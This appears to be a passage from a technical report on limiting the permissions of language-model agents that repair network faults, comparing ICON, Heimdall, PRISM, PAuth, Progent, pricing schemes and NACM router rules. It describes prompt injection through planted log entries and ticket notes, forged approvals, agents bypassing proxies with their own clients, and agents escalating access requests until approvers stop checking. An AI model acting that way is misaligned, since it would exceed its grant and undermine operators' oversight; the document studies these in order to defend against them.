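The standard data model for IP settings, *A YANG Data Model for IP Management* (Bjorklund, 2018), gives each interface an IPv4 branch with its own MTU value, so a rule can grant access to that value on one interface and nothing else. The model stores the MTU as a 16-bit number and would accept both 1,400 and 9,000, so a separate check has to limit the values.

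A general operator account can change the MTU on 400 × 50 = 20,000 interfaces, but the task needs only 2. The excess factor, which is the number of objects an account can change divided by the number the task needs, is therefore 10,000. This is a useful first figure because anyone can calculate it from an inventory, but it gives the same weight to a link that serves a single office as to one that carries a region's traffic.

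A weighted version corrects for this. Each interface gets a weight, such as the traffic it carries, and the factor is the total weight of the interfaces the account can change divided by the total weight of those the task needs. If the two interfaces carry 1 percent of the total, the factor is 100. If they carry 0.001 percent, it is 100,000. The factor is lower for the busy link because a larger share of the danger lies in permissions the task needs.

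Measurements on configurations show how uneven the weights can be. Wang and colleagues built Heimdall to control the risk from outside technicians who work on a company's routers. Heimdall divides configurations into blocks, each of which sets up one feature, such as an interface or a routing protocol, and works out which computers' connections depend on each block. Even in large test networks, one of which had 5,248 blocks, changing the riskiest block could affect up to half of all connections, and changing the eight riskiest could affect more than 90 percent.

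The count also ignores how powerful each operation is. The factor of 10,000 covers only changes to the MTU, but an operator account can usually also shut an interface down or change its address. Noyan accounts for this by giving each high-risk permission 3 points, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. The 15 permissions in that study total 31 points.

### Inspection, diagnosis and change agents

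Different kinds of work call for differently shaped grants. Sun and colleagues contrast an inspection agent, which may only query network status, with a configuration change agent, which may modify settings. Zhao and colleagues add a fault-handling agent that may query topology, resources and performance but may not configure services. In the example network, the three might hold these permissions:

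| Agent | Reading | Tests | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A few health and configuration values on all 400 routers | None | None |
| Diagnosis | Many kinds of data on routers near the fault | Test packets, within limits | None |
| Change | The settings in the plan and the counters that show the result | A check of the repaired link | Only the settings in the approved plan |

Dividing the work this way also resolves the network management agent draft's contradiction over whether a fault agent may carry out repairs, because the fault agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and the change agent performs the writes.

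These categories are roles, and a role still grants many permissions that a given task doesn't need. In Noyan's experiment, limiting an agent to its department's permissions cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 percent compared with giving it every permission. Adding a limit for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. The tasks came from an invented company with six departments that used office tools, so the size of the gap may not carry over to networks. The 84.4 percent also includes permissions that the software wrongly removed.

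Roles are still useful as an outer limit on permissions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends setting a fixed maximum for each role and allowing only a narrower set of tools at each step. An error in a task grant then can't give an inspection agent write access.

### Separating the proposal from the change

Requirement CTL-6 in Wu and colleagues' ICON draft divides authority further, into five roles: read-only, propose, validate, approve and execute. Each role has its own credentials and permissions, and no agent or operator may hold all five without a supervisor's explicit authorization. In the MTU task, the agent reads and proposes, the controller validates the value against the design, and the engineer approves. A separate credential, issued only after approval, permits the change. The task grant above therefore becomes two credentials, one for reading and one for writing.

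An agent with four of the five roles would comply with CTL-6 as worded, but an agent that can propose, approve and execute its own changes is dangerous even if another component validates them. Separating roles between two agents also achieves little if both use the same model and input, since planted text that misleads the proposer may also mislead the validator. Ordinary software that compares the proposed MTU with the design value doesn't have this weakness.

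Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, also separate proposals from execution. They grade a control system's authority from C0 to C4. At C0, people choose and approve every substantive action. At C1, the system proposes and a person approves each action. At C2, the system handles routine tasks within guardrails and escalates the rest. At C3, it acts across a broader scope without approval for each action, and at C4 it governs itself within a declared domain.

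A system's level on the scale is separate from its reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues place a language-model assistant that drafts configuration changes at C0 or C1 because the model has no authority to commit them. Google's B4 traffic controller, which optimizes over explicit objectives, reaches C2. A better model therefore does not by itself justify broader permissions.

Requiring a person to approve every action would be slow, so ICON adjusts the checks to the risk. Before acting, CTL-1 has the agent classify each action as low, medium, high or critical based on the type of operation, the device's role and the possible effect on network stability. Policy software then applies the matching approval process.

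The risk of correcting an MTU setting, for example, depends on the device's role. On some Juniper platforms, changing the MTU takes the link down and brings it up again. On others, the physical link stays up but every routing session on the interface resets. Even a correct change can therefore interrupt traffic. An operator might rate the change as medium risk on an access link to one office, but critical on a backbone link with no spare path.

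CTL-1's main weakness is that it relies on the agent to judge its own action. An agent that has accepted a planted explanation of a fault may well classify the wrong repair as low risk. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's output should be an input to an authorization decision, never the decision itself. By that standard, the agent may suggest a risk class, but software outside the agent should also calculate one from the operation and the device, and the higher of the two should apply.

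CTL-2 sets a maximum blast radius for each action, measured in devices, links, services, customers and traffic volume. For the MTU task, an operator might allow two devices, one link and a fixed amount of rerouted traffic. The limits on customers and traffic cover effects that a count of interfaces doesn't measure. The draft again has the agent estimate the blast radius and abort if it exceeds the limit, unless a human operator overrides it.

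Heimdall shows that software can make such an estimate without relying on whoever requests the change. It calculates the dependencies in advance from the routers' configurations. Tracing them took under ten seconds even in a network of 272 routers, although producing the full list of affected computers for every block took longer. The customer has to supply the value and location of each asset, and the estimate's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of those records.

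CTL-8 lets operators designate high-risk operations that need explicit human approval, and recommends escalation chains that pass a request from one named person to the next. Approval protects the network only if the approver can judge the request. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the agent, and the limits of the agent's authority. The approver should be able to approve once, narrow the scope, edit the arguments or refuse. For the MTU task, the engineer would see the old and new values on both interfaces, the design entry behind the new value, and a warning that routing sessions will reset.

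They also warn that too many approval requests lead people to approve them mechanically. An operator that asks people to approve every counter reading will probably get worse decisions about the MTU.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

An engineer usually can't list every step of a diagnosis in advance, which is part of why an agent is useful. The packet loss reported in the ticket could come from an MTU mismatch, a failing optical module, an overloaded queue or a misplaced traffic filter, and each would require different data and a different repair. The same problem arises with human technicians. Wang and colleagues report that even experienced operators find it hard to determine which commands a task requires, so most devices give a user either full control or read-only access.

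This difficulty is a good reason not to fix every permission at the start, but it applies much more to read permissions than to write permissions. A diagnosis can take an unpredictable path, but the repair is usually small. In the network that Wang and colleagues surveyed, three-quarters of operations on the backbone over one month changed no more than 20 percent of the configuration.

The first grant for the MTU ticket can therefore allow fairly broad read access around A and B and no write access. Once the agent has a diagnosis and the engineer has approved its plan, a second grant adds write access to the two MTU settings. If the cause turns out to be a traffic filter, the second grant covers the filter instead. The engineer can judge whether a proposed repair is reasonable without having to predict it in advance.

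When the diagnosis still leaves several possible repairs, Heimdall grants write access in stages. It ranks configuration blocks by how likely they are to contain the fault and opens them to the technician one group at a time. A technician who can't fix the fault with the current group requests the next. The customer decides in advance how to respond to requests at each level of risk, for example by approving low-risk requests automatically, reviewing medium-risk ones and stopping the work above a certain level.

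Wang and colleagues tested this with ten engineers from a network vendor, who worked on 33 tickets in three emulated networks of 10 to 13 routers. The engineers finished 93 of 99 attempts within the time limit. In 92 percent of those 93, the engineer never needed access to anything riskier than the faulty block itself. Waiting for access and other procedures took 7.4 percent of working time on average.

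Hard tickets fared worse, with over a quarter of attempts that lasted more than about 17 minutes needing riskier access than the faulty block required. The order of the groups also matters. In a simulation on one network, ranking blocks by the causes of past tickets carried 60 percent less risk than a random order for half of the tickets. The archive from step 5 can also be used for this ranking.

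These results come from people, and agents may behave differently. Some of the engineers asked for more access before they had properly diagnosed the fault. An agent with the same habit could request one group after another until it had access to most of the configuration, or send so many requests that the approver began granting them without checking. Staged grants therefore need a limit on total access as well as on each stage.

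### The risks of read access

Broad read access also carries risks. Heimdall restricts only writing, because limits on reading might get in the technicians' way and the threat from reading a configuration is hard to measure. But router configurations can contain password hashes, keys for routing sessions and credentials for monitoring systems. An attacker who obtains a working credential can log in without the agent, turning read access into write access. Topology data shows which links are worth attacking, and interface descriptions often contain customers' names. Noyan places permission to read a company's database in the highest of the three risk tiers.

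Wu and colleagues list network topology, personal information and credentials among the data that a system must redact before it stores or exports records of an agent's activity. This redaction protects the records, but by then the model has already received the secrets. If an outside company hosts the model, the secrets have also left the operator's systems. The tool server therefore needs to remove secrets before it returns output to the agent.

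Readings that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in database security, where someone combines several permitted queries to work out a protected fact. An agent might combine a circuit list, a topology map and a few tickets, and discover that a hospital's two supposedly independent lines pass through the same router. Limiting each tool separately would not prevent this, because each reading is allowed. Surapani and colleagues list possible remedies, such as tracking where information came from and capping the number of queries, but regard the problem as unsolved.

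Reading also uses the router's own resources. Requesting a full routing table, or turning on a debug mode that logs every packet, can slow down a router that is already in trouble, and an agent can send such requests much faster than a person. ICON's requirement CTL-3 sets rate limits per device, per operator and for the whole network, and caps the number of simultaneous tasks. The system queues or rejects anything above a limit and notifies the agent. Without that notice, an agent that receives only a timeout may retry or switch to a heavier command.

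An agent can have read access to many devices if it reads only a little from each one. Counters, link states and individual settings reveal fairly little and put little load on the router, so an agent can read them across a whole region. Full configurations and logs are more sensitive, so the agent should get them only for routers that the evidence points to, with secrets removed. Packet captures copy customers' traffic and debug modes can overload a router, so both should require an engineer's approval, as write permissions do.

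## Software that narrows an agent's permissions automatically

Deriving permissions by hand works for recurring tickets but is too slow for an operator with tens of thousands of tickets a day, each with its own devices, values and time window. For human users, role mining automates this by grouping people into roles based on the permissions they have used. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) gives two reasons why this fails for agents. A newly deployed agent has no history, and frequent use of a permission doesn't show that a task needs it. An operator can use logs to narrow an agent's permissions after some months in service, but the agent needs permissions as soon as it starts work.

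Researchers have therefore built software that works out the limits from the task itself. There are three main approaches:

| Approach | Input | Steps | Output | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict permissions before the run | The task, the available tools and sometimes test runs | Work out which tools or calls the task needs | A set of permissions for the task | The task turns out to need something else |
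| Check each call against rules | The task, the current rules and each tool call | Compare the call with the rules, and update the rules as information arrives | An approval or refusal of each call | Planted text influences the updates |
| Put a price on privilege | Risk levels, costs and sometimes a budget | Charge for access, or choose the cheapest route to the goal | A plan that uses less privilege | The prices are wrong, or the agent ignores them |

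### Predicting permissions before the run

PRISM, which appeared in November 2026, relies on a simple test. It takes a tool away and checks whether the agent can still finish the task. The runs take place in a sandbox, a simulated environment that resets before each run. A tool's necessity is the difference between two success rates, with the agent's other tools held constant:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

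In one case, an operations agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93 percent to 5 percent without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8 percent without the tool for creating a report. Removing the terminal, which the agent had used in 31 percent of its runs, made no measurable difference because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. A method based on frequency of use would have kept the terminal, one of the agent's riskiest tools.

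Testing one tool at a time isn't enough, because two tools may do the same job. Removing either one then changes nothing, while removing both breaks the task. But 47 tools have about 140 trillion possible subsets, far too many to test. PRISM handles this in five steps:

1. It runs the agent with different sets of tools removed, favouring sets whose outcome is uncertain, that contain high-risk tools, or that leave the agent with few tools. Each benchmark gets 512 runs.
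2. It trains a model on the outcomes to estimate the success rate for sets it never tried.
3. It groups tasks with similar needs into roles, and stops adding roles when another would barely improve success.
4. For each role, it searches for small tool sets that keep the tasks feasible and limit what an attacker could reach. It offers an administrator several to choose from.
5. A classifier reads the description of each new task and assigns a role. If it is unsure, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and the user must confirm any others. This happened in 6.8 percent of sessions.

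Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, and averaged the results over four language models from 2024:

| Measure | All tools allowed | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 45.7 | 9.9 per role (78.3% fewer) |
| Task success | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection tests in which a high-risk action ran | 58.2% | 6.1% |

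The 1.2-point drop in task success could be due to chance. "Blast radius" here means the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst single entry point by feeding one tool's output into another. It doesn't measure how many devices or customers an action could affect.

Results were weakest on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools and the highest share of risky ones. Success there was 71.3 percent and the blast radius was 23.6 percent. Luo and colleagues also warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than live systems, so a tool set that works in the sandbox may be too small for live use.

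A more basic limitation for network operations is that PRISM decides only whether an agent may call a tool. In the MTU task, it could withhold the tool that replaces a whole configuration. But an agent whose role includes the tool for setting an MTU could still write to all 20,000 interfaces, so the excess factor for that setting would remain 10,000. The sandbox also has to include repairs that fail. If every simulated repair succeeds, removing a separate rollback tool makes no difference, so PRISM would drop a tool the agent needs when a real change goes wrong.

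PAuth limits both the tools an agent can call and the arguments of each call. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a replacement for the permissions in OAuth, a web standard for giving one program access to another. An OAuth permission can allow an agent to transfer money but typically doesn't specify the amount or the recipient.

Suppose an engineer's task is to set the MTU on both interfaces of one link to the value in the design database. Under PAuth, the engineer signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives it. A language model on each server translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts from the program the calls this server should receive and how each argument should be calculated. In this example, the controller should receive two calls, both using the value that the database returns for the link.

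The database signs its answer, so the agent can't alter it. If the agent takes 1,400 as the correct MTU because of a planted log entry, the controller detects the mismatch with the signed value of 9,000 and prompts the engineer before doing anything. The protection depends on the database being correct and on the engineer checking the task before signing.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also sent 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment, and PAuth stopped them all. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something the agent had to look up. After the researchers filled in the missing information, all 100 ran without questions. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task,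 depending on the model, and each server's operator has to pay for its own.

Those 29 interruptions matter because network tickets are often vague. A ticket that reads "Customer reports packet loss" gives almost no information about which calls the diagnosis will need. If a model must work out a value during the run, PAuth treats that value as unknown and asks the user about calls that depend on it. It therefore suits repair, when the devices and the value are known, better than diagnosis. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt could request broader permissions than the user intended.

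### Checking each call against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the arguments. A rule might allow the agent to set an MTU only if the interface is one of the two on the link and the value is 9,000. The checker applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and refuses any call that no rule covers. When it refuses a call, by default it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way.

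A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change, without seeing the result. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if the answer is yes.

Because that result may contain planted text, Progent checks the proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules P′ allow. The proposal narrows the agent's privileges if

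A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the new rules take effect immediately. If there is one, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval. In the MTU task, the check could work like this:

| Proposed change to the rules | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the MTU to 9,000 after reading the design | Narrowing | Takes effect |
| Allow reading of counters on a neighbouring router | Expansion | Waits for approval |
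| Allow removal of a traffic filter, after reading a planted note | Expansion | Waits for approval |
| Limit the MTU to 1,400, after reading a planted note | Narrowing | Takes effect |

Narrowing an agent's permissions is safe for the rest of the network, but not always for the task. Shi and colleagues consider it safe because it only removes permissions. But if a planted note leads the model to limit the permitted MTU to 1,400, the agent can write only that wrong value, and restoring 9,000 counts as an expansion. An attacker who can't gain new permissions for the agent may therefore still be able to block a repair or steer it to a bad setting.

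On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial rules, since only 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded when the rules were never updated. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests.

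In the AgentDojo tests, a standing rule allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the results are better evidence for limits on writing data than for limits on reading it. Luo and colleagues also tested Progent on AgentDojo's injection cases, and a high-risk action ran in 20.5 percent of them. They wrote the rules from templates, used different models, and counted any high-risk action, so their figure doesn't contradict the 1.0 percent. The difference suggests that the result depends heavily on who writes the rules and what counts as a successful attack.

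Progent can check only the calls that pass through it. One version runs as a proxy, which needs no change to the agent's code but can't control tools built into the agent. An agent with its own NETCONF client could bypass that proxy, just as it could bypass the controller.

MiniScope and AgenTRIM also enforce limits outside the model. MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, uses the fact that some OAuth permissions include others. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it orders the permissions and then solves an integer program, an optimization over whole-number choices, to find the set with the lowest total weight. Router configurations may suit this method because YANG already arranges settings in a tree. Permission to edit an interface's whole branch includes permission to edit its MTU, so the software could choose the narrower one. The quality of the choice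 depends on the weight assigned to each permission.

Surapani and colleagues report that AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface before the run, then filters the agent's list of tools at every step. For example, such a filter could hide the tool for setting an MTU while the agent reads logs. If the filter misjudges which step the agent has reached, the tool will be missing when the agent needs it.

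### Putting a price on privilege

Most of these systems refuse excess access without telling the agent how much privilege each option would use. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would show the agent each option's price. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a maximum its owner sets. It pays for the extra access by the minute, from a budget that refills over time, and can return permissions early to save money.

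The price per minute is

s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight w reflects the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. No budget can buy all three together.

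Suppose the agent in the MTU task has read an untrusted ticket note and requests write access to the two interfaces. The session then has two of the three properties, so it uses 3 × (3 + 3) = 18 units a minute. Parkinson and colleagues' example budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 a minute, would last at most 600 ÷ (18 − 5), or about 46 minutes. An agent that took write access at 02:00 just in case would lose it before 03:00. One that finished its diagnosis first and then held the access for ten minutes would use about 180 units.

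The forbidden combination would also affect how operators divide the work. If the agent reads both ticket notes and full router configurations, which are sensitive, it can't get write access in that session. The restriction remains even after the agent gives up its read access, because the data may still be in the model's context. A separate change agent would have to make the repair, working from a plan that trusted software or a person had checked.

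Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a short simulation that involved no real agents. A coding agent that reads first and writes only when ready uses 93 units of its budget, compared with 240 if it requests both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start. An agent under attack gains read access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs out, but it cannot publish them because the proposal forbids that combination of permissions.

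Nobody yet knows whether language models would respond to such prices. In a separate experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, labels and an instruction to prefer low privilege reduced the use of stronger tools but did not eliminate it. The budget and the forbidden combinations would apply even to a model that ignored the prices, because separate software issues the credentials, but only if every path to the equipment requires those credentials. A budget also limits how long an agent holds access, but that is a weak defence against a single bad write, which takes only a moment.

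Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use prices differently. Their method, risk-aware gating, dates from June 2026 and gives the prices to conventional planning software, which decides what the language model can see. Each tool has a description of the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. The software searches for a sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

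score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk. The model sees only the tools for the next step, and a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted source establishes that its use is authorized. In the MTU task, the tool for changing the setting would appear only after the engineer approved the plan.

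Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. Injected instructions succeeded every time when the agent could see all the tools, and in 25 percent of trials when the software chose tools by need alone. With risk-aware gating, they never succeeded. The rate fell from 25 percent to zero for all seven commercial and open language models tested. This uniformity follows from the design, since no model can call a tool that the system withholds. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the software prevents attacks on the permitted tools or their arguments.

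The more permissive setting of λ caused more false denials. At λ = 2, every task succeeded, but at λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed. The lower setting made the planner choose a short route through a risky tool, and the authorization check then hid that tool. The agent never took the longer route, which included the step that would have authorized the action.

The protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorization. A ticket note that reads "approved by the shift lead" must never count as approval. The software must read the approval from the system where the shift lead approves changes.

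### What the tests measured

The table gives the published results. Blank cells mark figures that the study does not report.

| System | Benchmark | Attack success | Task success | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AgentDojo, τ-bench, ToolEmu | 6.1%, down from 58.2% (AgentDojo only) | 78.2%, compared with 79.4% | |
| PAuth | AuthBench | 0 of 634 calls | | 29% of tasks with original wording, 0% after rewording |
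| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | 76.3% in PRISM's three-benchmark comparison | |
| Progent | ASB | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | | |
| Elastic least privilege | None | | | |
| Risk-aware gating (λ = 2) | RiskGate | 0%, down from 100% | 100%, unchanged | 0% of tasks that needed a risky action |

PAuth's figure counts questions to the user, not outright refusals. Progent presents task success in charts and concludes that it stayed close to its level without protection.

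The agents in these tests sent emails, moved money, booked travel and handled customer requests, all in simulation. None of the tests involved a router, network controller or network emulator. PRISM's operations assistant comes closest, but it read software deployment logs. The nearest evidence from networks is Heimdall, which staged write access for human technicians on emulated routers. Researchers could run a proper test on an emulator like the one in NetConfArena if they varied the agent's permissions as well as the model.

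The column for false denials has the most gaps. False denials matter as much as attack success, because a system that refuses everything would block every attack. Task success is a poor substitute for measuring them because an agent may find another way after a refusal, as PRISM's assistant did without its terminal. The task then counts as a success, even if the alternative took longer or used a worse tool. Task success rates also reflect failures unrelated to permissions, such as the roughly 20 percent of tasks that agents failed in PRISM's tests even with every tool available.

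A false-denial rate also needs a clear unit, such as calls or tasks. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1 percent of the calls that tasks require, and a diagnosis takes 20 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one call is refused is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. The rate per task is therefore more informative for an operator. The time each interruption adds also matters, because a question that nobody answers before 04:00 on a night shift has the same effect as a refusal.

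Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these systems, and propose six. Applied to network operations, they would cover the following:

- Attack prevention: how often planted text leads to an action outside the task, including the wrong value on a permitted interface.
- False denials: how many tickets stall because the system refuses a necessary action.
- User burden: how many decisions each shift of engineers has to make, and how long each takes.
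- Latency: how much time the system adds before the first action and at each call.
- Compatibility: whether the output works with the operator's existing identity systems and the access rules on its devices.
- Audit: whether the records still connect each action to a task and to the person who authorized it.

PRISM needs about 13 minutes of computing for its benchmarks with 32 sandboxes running in parallel, but it does this before deployment, not for each ticket. Risk-aware gating increased the text that models processed by about 17 percent because agents took extra steps to obtain authorization. A network operator would need to measure the computing time and the added text again, since an emulated router can take much longer to reset than a simulated mailbox.

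### Whether a minimum set exists

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* objects to the whole approach because a language model, unlike a script, has no fixed function from which an analyst could work out the permissions it needs. The model "represents all possible programs at once", so the smallest set of permissions that covers everything it might do would be nearly all of them.

The usual reply is to attach the permissions to the task, as the grant for the MTU task does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* itself takes this view, and treats the right policy as unknown until a user specifies the task. In its example, an agent that must comment on one issue in a code-hosting system needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box.

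This answers the objection for well-defined tasks, but a diagnosis may change direction with every reading. Progent lets the permissions change too, and checks each change for expansion. The same paper calls for rule languages that allow this kind of formal reasoning. It also identifies a remaining problem with follow-up tasks. By the time a user assigns one, the agent may have read planted text, which could influence the new permissions. Clearing the agent's context removes the danger but also discards everything the agent has learned about the fault.

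A task may also have several minimal sets of permissions. An agent that needs the intended MTU could read it from either the design database or a saved configuration. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so least privilege doesn't determine which one to grant. MiniScope uses costs to choose, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. PRISM leaves the decision to an administrator, who in the bug-report case could choose between creating a new report and commenting on an existing one.

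The objection is therefore strong against permanent permissions for a general-purpose agent but much weaker against a grant for one ticket. The operator needs that grant to be small enough to be safe and doesn't have to prove that it is the smallest possible.

### Why a model shouldn't set its own limits

Most of these systems use a language model to decide which permissions a task needs. If the same model could also apply its decision, planted text that misled it would change both its actions and its limits. Adding a second model as a checker helps only partly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* considers a checker that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and real attackers can search for inputs that fool the checker instead of relying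 on luck.

One precaution is to have the model propose limits before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which does this for coding agents. A model predicts the permissions before it can see the text of the code repository or the output of tools. The surrounding software validates the prediction and makes it the upper limit on permissions for the whole task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another approach, in which a model extracts structured facts and fixed rules determine the decision. For example, a model could extract the link's name and the type of repair from a ticket, and ordinary software could look up the permissions for that type of repair.

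These precautions reduce the model's influence, but a deterministic check can test only the property its designers specified. Progent's solver can prove that new rules allow more than the old ones, but not that the agent needs the extra access or that the original rules were right. Someone who knows the network has to judge that, either in advance through fixed rules or at the time of the request.

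*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) takes the strictest position. Reviewed files specify the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can neither write nor expand them. This avoids the danger but brings back the manual work that automation was meant to remove. People who approve requests one at a time may start to do so mechanically. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests, though most of those requests may have been reasonable.

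For the MTU task, a workable compromise is to let a model propose the agent's permissions from the engineer's instruction, before it reads logs or ticket notes. Fixed rules would reject anything above the maximum for the agent's role and could automatically approve extra reads of low-risk data, such as counters on a neighbouring router. The engineer would see the interfaces and MTU value before deciding on any new write permission, and would have to make only one or two such decisions during the night.

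## Enforcing the limits on devices, controllers and tool servers

A task grant protects the network only if some component refuses requests that the grant doesn't cover. A request passes through the tool server and the controller on its way from the agent to a router, and each component has different information to check it against.

| Enforcement point | What it receives | What it can refuse | What it usually lacks |
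|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | The tool's name, its arguments and the agent's token | A tool, interface or value outside the grant | Knowledge of other changes in progress |
| Controller | The whole change, on every router involved | A change that breaks the design or affects too much of the network | The agent's identity, if the tool server logs in as itself |
| Router, over NETCONF | A username, an operation and the data it touches | An operation or setting outside the account's rules | The task, the agent and the other routers' settings |
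| Router, at the command line | A username and the text of a command | A command outside the account's rules | The task, the agent and the other routers' settings |

For the MTU task, the tool server can refuse a value of 1,400 because the number is one of the tool's arguments. The controller can also reject a plan that corrects only one end of the link. Router A can't detect that mistake because it doesn't hold router B's configuration. But every change to a router must go through the router itself, even when an agent uses its own NETCONF client. Operators therefore need firm limits on the router, even though the tool server and controller can apply more precise ones.

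### How NACM reaches a decision

Under NACM, as Bierman and Bjorklund define it, a router makes up to two checks. It checks whether the user may invoke the operation at all, for example "edit-config", which edits a configuration. If the operation touches data, the router also checks each node, meaning each element of the YANG tree, that the request would read or change. Both checks follow the same steps:

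1. If an administrator has switched NACM off, the router permits the request. It also permits everything in a recovery session, an emergency login for repairing broken access rules.
2. The router takes the username from the login and finds the groups that include it. By default, it adds any groups that the login system reports.
3. It goes through its rule lists in order and skips those that apply only to other groups.
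4. Within each remaining list, it compares the request with the rules in order. An operation rule matches by name. A data rule matches if the node lies at or below the rule's path and the rule covers the type of access, which can be create, read, update or delete.
5. The first rule that matches decides the outcome, even if a later one is stricter.
6. If no rule matches, the router refuses any access that the data model marks as denied by default. Otherwise it applies three general defaults.

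Those defaults let an account with no rules of its own read almost all of the configuration and invoke most operations, but they don't let it change the configuration. The operations that need an explicit rule include "delete-config" and "kill-session", which ends another user's session.

These defaults are too generous for an agent. Passwords and keys are readable unless the data model marks them as sensitive or an administrator adds a rule. Bierman and Bjorklund also warn that a user without write access can still block other people's work by locking the configuration, and that operations added by vendors may have undocumented side effects.

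The router returns an "access-denied" error for a forbidden write, but it answers a forbidden read with a normal reply that leaves out the data. An agent that requests error counters it is not allowed to read could therefore conclude that the interface has no errors. To prevent this, the tool server can compare each reply with the request and tell the agent which items are missing.

### Rules for the MTU task

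Router A applies the rules below to the change credential, which the agent receives after the engineer approves its plan. The faulty link uses interface ge-0/0/7 on this router. Router B has the same rules with its own interface name. The paths are illustrative; they follow the IETF's standard models, but many routers use their vendor's models instead.

| Rule | What it matches | Access | Action |
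|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operations get, get-config, lock, unlock, edit-config, commit and discard-changes (one rule for each) | Execute | Permit |
| 2 | `/interfaces/interface[name='ge-0/0/7']/ipv4/mtu` | Read, update | Permit |
| 3 | `/interfaces/interface[name='ge-0/0/7']/description` | All | Deny |
| 4 | `/interfaces/interface[name='ge-0/0/7']` | Read | Permit |
| 5 | `/interfaces/interface` | All | Deny |
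| 6 | `/interfaces` | Read | Permit |
| 7 | Everything | All | Deny |

Only rule 2 permits a write. Rule 4 lets the agent read the interface's counters, and rule 3 withholds the free-text description, which may contain a customer's name or a planted instruction. Rule 5 has no interface name, so it covers every interface on the router. Rule 6 is needed because when a user can't read a node, the router also omits everything beneath it. Without rule 6, the final denial would hide the whole interface tree, including the MTU.

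Two edits to the same interface show how the rules work:

| Stage | Set the MTU to 9,000 | Shut the interface down |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | edit-config, which rule 1 permits | edit-config, which rule 1 permits |
| Node and access | The MTU, update | The "enabled" setting, update |
| Data rules | Rule 2 matches | Rules 2 and 3 cover other nodes, rule 4 covers only reading, and rule 5 matches |
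| Result | Permitted | "access-denied" error |

On a router that keeps a draft configuration separate from the live one, the agent must then commit its edit. The router compares the two versions and checks the agent's permission to change only the nodes that differ. Only one MTU value differs here, so the commit succeeds. If an engineer had left an unfinished change in a shared draft, the commit would include that change too, and NACM would refuse the commit, so the agent needs to lock the draft before editing.

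The order of the lists matters as much as their content, because the router stops at the first rule that matches. If an older list that lets all users change any interface came before this one, the router would never reach the narrower rules. The same problem arises if the agent's account also belongs to the engineers' group, so the account should belong to one group only, and its list should come first.

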